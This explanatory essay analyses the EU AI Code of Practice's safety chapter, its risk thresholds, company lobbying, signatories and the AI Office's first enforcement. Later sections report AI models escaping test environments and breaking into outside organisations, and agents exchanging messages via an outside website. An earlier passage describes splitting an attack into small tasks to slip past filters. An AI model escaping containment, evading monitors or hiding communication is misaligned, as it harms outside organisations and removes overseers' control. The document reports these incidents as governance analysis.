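The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If one of Tarn's customers used Heron for a serious break-in at a bank, Tarn would have five days to report it. Tarn would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It would also have to consider whether the break-in undermined its case for releasing Heron.

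### Who decides what is acceptable

The design's main weakness is that Tarn could follow every rule and still choose every number that decided the outcome. Safety-critical industries usually judge acceptable risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Code combines the two approaches but gives capabilities the larger role. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm and consider both in their decision, but they can define their tiers by capability alone. Tarn's tiers depend on how often Heron breaks into a simulated network, with no estimate of how many real attacks would follow or how many would be too many.

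*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning such requirements into a working system. The paper also lists quantitative risk indicators among the requirements, which overstates how strict the Code is. The tiers must be measurable, but a company can estimate a risk as simply "moderate" or "critical".

The companies' frameworks suggest how they may use this freedom. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not make clear what probability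 of this it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks like Tarn's five in 100.

The study covered only published commitments, so the scores do not show that companies manage risk badly in practice. The standard was also demanding, because the older industries have had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, one of the 12 in the study.

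The Code is firmer than many of these frameworks about what happens when safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Under the Code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must not proceed. The changelog rule addresses another problem identified in the study, that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its review bodies with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0 of its framework, and allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk its model added compared with competitors' models.

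Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why version 3 of its policy no longer included a commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it still must not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, even if its competitors carry on. However, a signatory could try to argue that a risk is acceptable because rival models already pose it. The Code does not expressly exclude that argument, and its own exception for comparable models rests on a similar but more limited comparison.

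The best defence of this approach is that nobody can yet reliably calculate how likely a model is to cause a major cyberattack, so a limit fixed in 2025 might have been arbitrary. The AI Office will also see all the signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports and can compare them. If Tarn tolerates five successful jailbreaks in 100 and its closest rival tolerates one, the AI Office can ask why. The companies' freedom to set their own limits is therefore a serious weakness mainly if the AI Office does not question their choices.

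### How well the rules fit AI agents

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) considered the chapter's risk assessment rules fairly well suited to agents. Signatories must test a model with the kind of tools it will have when it is used, and look for unexpected behaviour. The risk sources they must consider include a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems.

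The safeguards fit agents less well, because filters and refusals work best when a user makes a single harmful request. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a hijacked financial advice agent whose individual answers may look helpful, but which steers the user towards bad decisions over many conversations. Heron's filter could fail similarly if an attacker divided a break-in into dozens of small tasks that a network administrator might plausibly request. Gardhouse and colleagues found staged access more promising, but it gives a provider no control over what approved customers build. The Code lists safeguards designed for agents only as examples, and providers decide which are appropriate. The chapter also contains no specific measures for stopping an agent in an emergency.

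These criticisms apply most strongly to agents that other companies build. A signatory that offers its own agents must monitor its model as part of those systems after release, so it has a chance of noticing a harmful sequence of actions. When a customer builds the agent, the provider may see only some of the agent's actions, and the harm may result from a combination of the model, the tools and the customer's settings. The incident deadlines are less useful here because they start only when the provider learns that its model was involved.

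## Pressure to delay, company signatures and the first enforcement

The US government, American technology companies and some of Europe's largest firms campaigned against the Code as a whole, or at least against finishing it on time, though their aims differed. This campaign ran alongside the arguments over single clauses.

### The American letter and the missed deadline

JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments to oppose adopting the Code as it then stood. President Trump had already called EU fines on American technology companies a form of taxation. Most of the companies covered by the Safety and Security Chapter are American, so the burden would fall mainly on them. The Commission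 replied that year that its digital laws bind every company selling in the EU, wherever it comes from, and that it would not trade those laws away in tariff talks.

Article 56 of the AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office missed that deadline by ten weeks, and the Commission explained that participants had asked for more time to comment. The schedule was already very tight when the American letter became public a week before the deadline, although the timing made it easy to suspect a link to the delay. The third draft had come out on 11 March, less than eight weeks before the deadline, and the chairs had taken about eight weeks to revise the second draft after its written survey closed.

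### The "stop the clock" appeal

The delay strengthened opponents' case. The rules for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August, and in June companies still had no final guide to them. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called for a pause in applying the Act. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop". It would cover general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive.

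Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period, because the deadlines were in the law. He was a little too firm in ruling out a grace period. The duties did start on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for another year, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) described that year as a grace period. The companies were right that 23 days was too short to adopt a new risk management system, but they did not face fines as soon as the duties began.

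The appeal partly succeeded. A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

### Adequacy, guidelines and signatures

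The European Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate at the start of August 2025, which allowed providers to use it as evidence of compliance. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they kept to the Code. Providers have a further incentive to sign because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

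On 18 July, the Commission published guidelines on which companies the rules cover. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares most businesses that fine-tune a model for their own customers.

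The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, none of them a leading developer, are no longer listed, and one new company has joined. Several signatories had opposed parts of the text. Mistral signed about three weeks after asking for a two-year pause, and Microsoft accepted the rule on outside evaluators that it had wanted to make voluntary. Google said when it signed that the Code still risked slowing European AI and exposing trade secrets.

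Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act, and warned that it would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. He cited European businesses' open letter in support. CCIA Europe thought the final text still put a disproportionate burden on providers.

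Kaplan's complaint about scope is arguable, and it resembles the one Microsoft and eco made about outside testing. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it cannot rely on a text that the AI Office has already accepted. No Chinese developer is on the list either, so the same applies to any Chinese company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, especially those on copyright. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to compliance for the duties it covers. Still, xAI's decision reflects well on the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4, because a company hostile to the rest of the Code was willing to accept its most demanding chapter.

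### What the chairs asked for

The nine chairs and vice-chairs behind the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* released a joint statement on the day of publication, and it now appears at the top of an online copy of the chapter. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, then devoted most of the statement to what the Commission still had to do.

Their most pressing worry was scope. They had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or at least give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The guidelines published eight days later explained how to contest it but did not change the threshold.

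The chairs also wanted the chapter reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On that timetable, the first review would be in July 2027, so it is too early to say that this request was refused.

The AI Office had fewer staff than the chairs wanted. They supported a call for 100 people in its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. In 2026, before enforcement began, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs had pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which paid technical experts far more than usual government rates and recruited them in person in California. Forty people is not a trivial team, but the chapter leaves most risk limits to the companies,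 so the AI Office needs specialists who can judge the companies' justifications.

The request for a whistleblower channel was more successful. People who work with providers can now report violations to the AI Office through a secure tool, and the office has promised confidentiality. The chairs had wanted more, including response deadlines and the rights that whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities.

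They also asked for a foresight unit, because they had found that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development. The AI Office now does some of this work. In November 2026 it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its Advisory Forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's list of members includes Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired Working Group 2, so two of the chapter's main drafters now advise the body that enforces it. But panel members serve part-time alongside other jobs, and the chairs had asked for permanent staff.

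Their last request was for the EU to be more active abroad. Virkkunen has since raised the issue of AI incidents through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but this has not yet led to an agreement.

### SB 53 and the European standards

In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which wrote similar ideas into law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

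The Code and California's SB 53 differ most in who sees the evidence and what a company must do about it. California relies on publication, so that outsiders can hold a company to its own promises. Under the Code, a company sends the full Model Report to the AI Office and must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. SB 53 has no rule against proceeding, and its penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation.

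Harmonised standards were supposed to eventually replace the Code. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have concentrated on the standards that the Commission requested for high-risk systems, and they missed their original deadline of April 2025. Those standards do not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models, so they will not replace the Safety and Security Chapter even when they are finished. The drafters meant the Code to be temporary, but it may have to last for some years.

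### The signatories' taskforce

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only persuade. It did this mainly through the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. The taskforce discusses how to apply the Code and can comment on draft guidance. It must meet at least once a year but has met more often.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, one of the chapter's weak points. These clauses, which appear in some companies' frameworks, allow a company to accept more risk from its own models if competitors deploy potentially unsafe ones. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate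 safeguards. This limits the argument that a risk is acceptable because rivals already pose it, but does not rule it out. Nobody has yet defined "exceptional circumstances", so each laboratory in a race with others could claim that its own situation qualifies.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that providers also keep wide discretion over how they evaluate biological risk. The taskforce can make their methods more alike only if providers are willing to discuss them in front of competitors.

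### The first information requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the articles of the Act that contain them:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
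| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines also cover misleading or incomplete answers and refusals to give access. The detailed procedure is in a regulation, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. It sets out, among other things, how a provider must give evaluators access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

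The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Virkkunen confirmed them to Euractiv that week. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office and had found its approach very cooperative until then, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On safety, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Except for evaluator access, which came from Working Group 4's part of the drafts, these are largely Working Group 3's subjects.

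Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies that ignore a request can expect another, then a fine if they still do not answer. Virkkunen said some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

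### OpenAI and Anthropic

By then, incidents disclosed by two signatories had given the AI Office more urgent questions to ask. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also filed an incident report about a separate case in which its agents used an outside website to exchange messages. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because Article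 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms she did not name had received formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported this from a news agency interview. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

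In November the Commission asked more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the Code in full. They wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

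### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for what happened. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of this limit, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both sides of the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to say an escaped agent has been put into service.

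An unnamed Commission official accepted that the AI Office would not police the testing phase itself, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Hugging Face breach had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a good reason to want a law that covers such escapes, but it does not show that the Act does, because somebody still has to explain how an accident amounts to placing a model on the market.

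Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains within the Act. The Commission would probably struggle to rely on this exception, even though the models attacked real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to collect data, and neither company meant its model to get out.

The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess risk. The chapter requires its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, to manage risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Under the July 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run. On this view, the failure was the poor risk assessment before the escape rather than the escape itself, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents this way.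 But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it interprets. If Article 2 really excludes everything before release, a signatory may have broken its commitment without breaking the Act, and the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act. A company would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it.

Both companies disclosed these breaches before 2 August 2026, the date the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied for a year. A company could also dispute any fine for conduct during that year.

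Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation may not end in a ruling on Article 2. Before the Commission orders measures under Article 93, it can hold talks in which a provider offers commitments, and then make them binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to stricter isolation of their test environments that way, which would leave open whether the Act covers a model under test.
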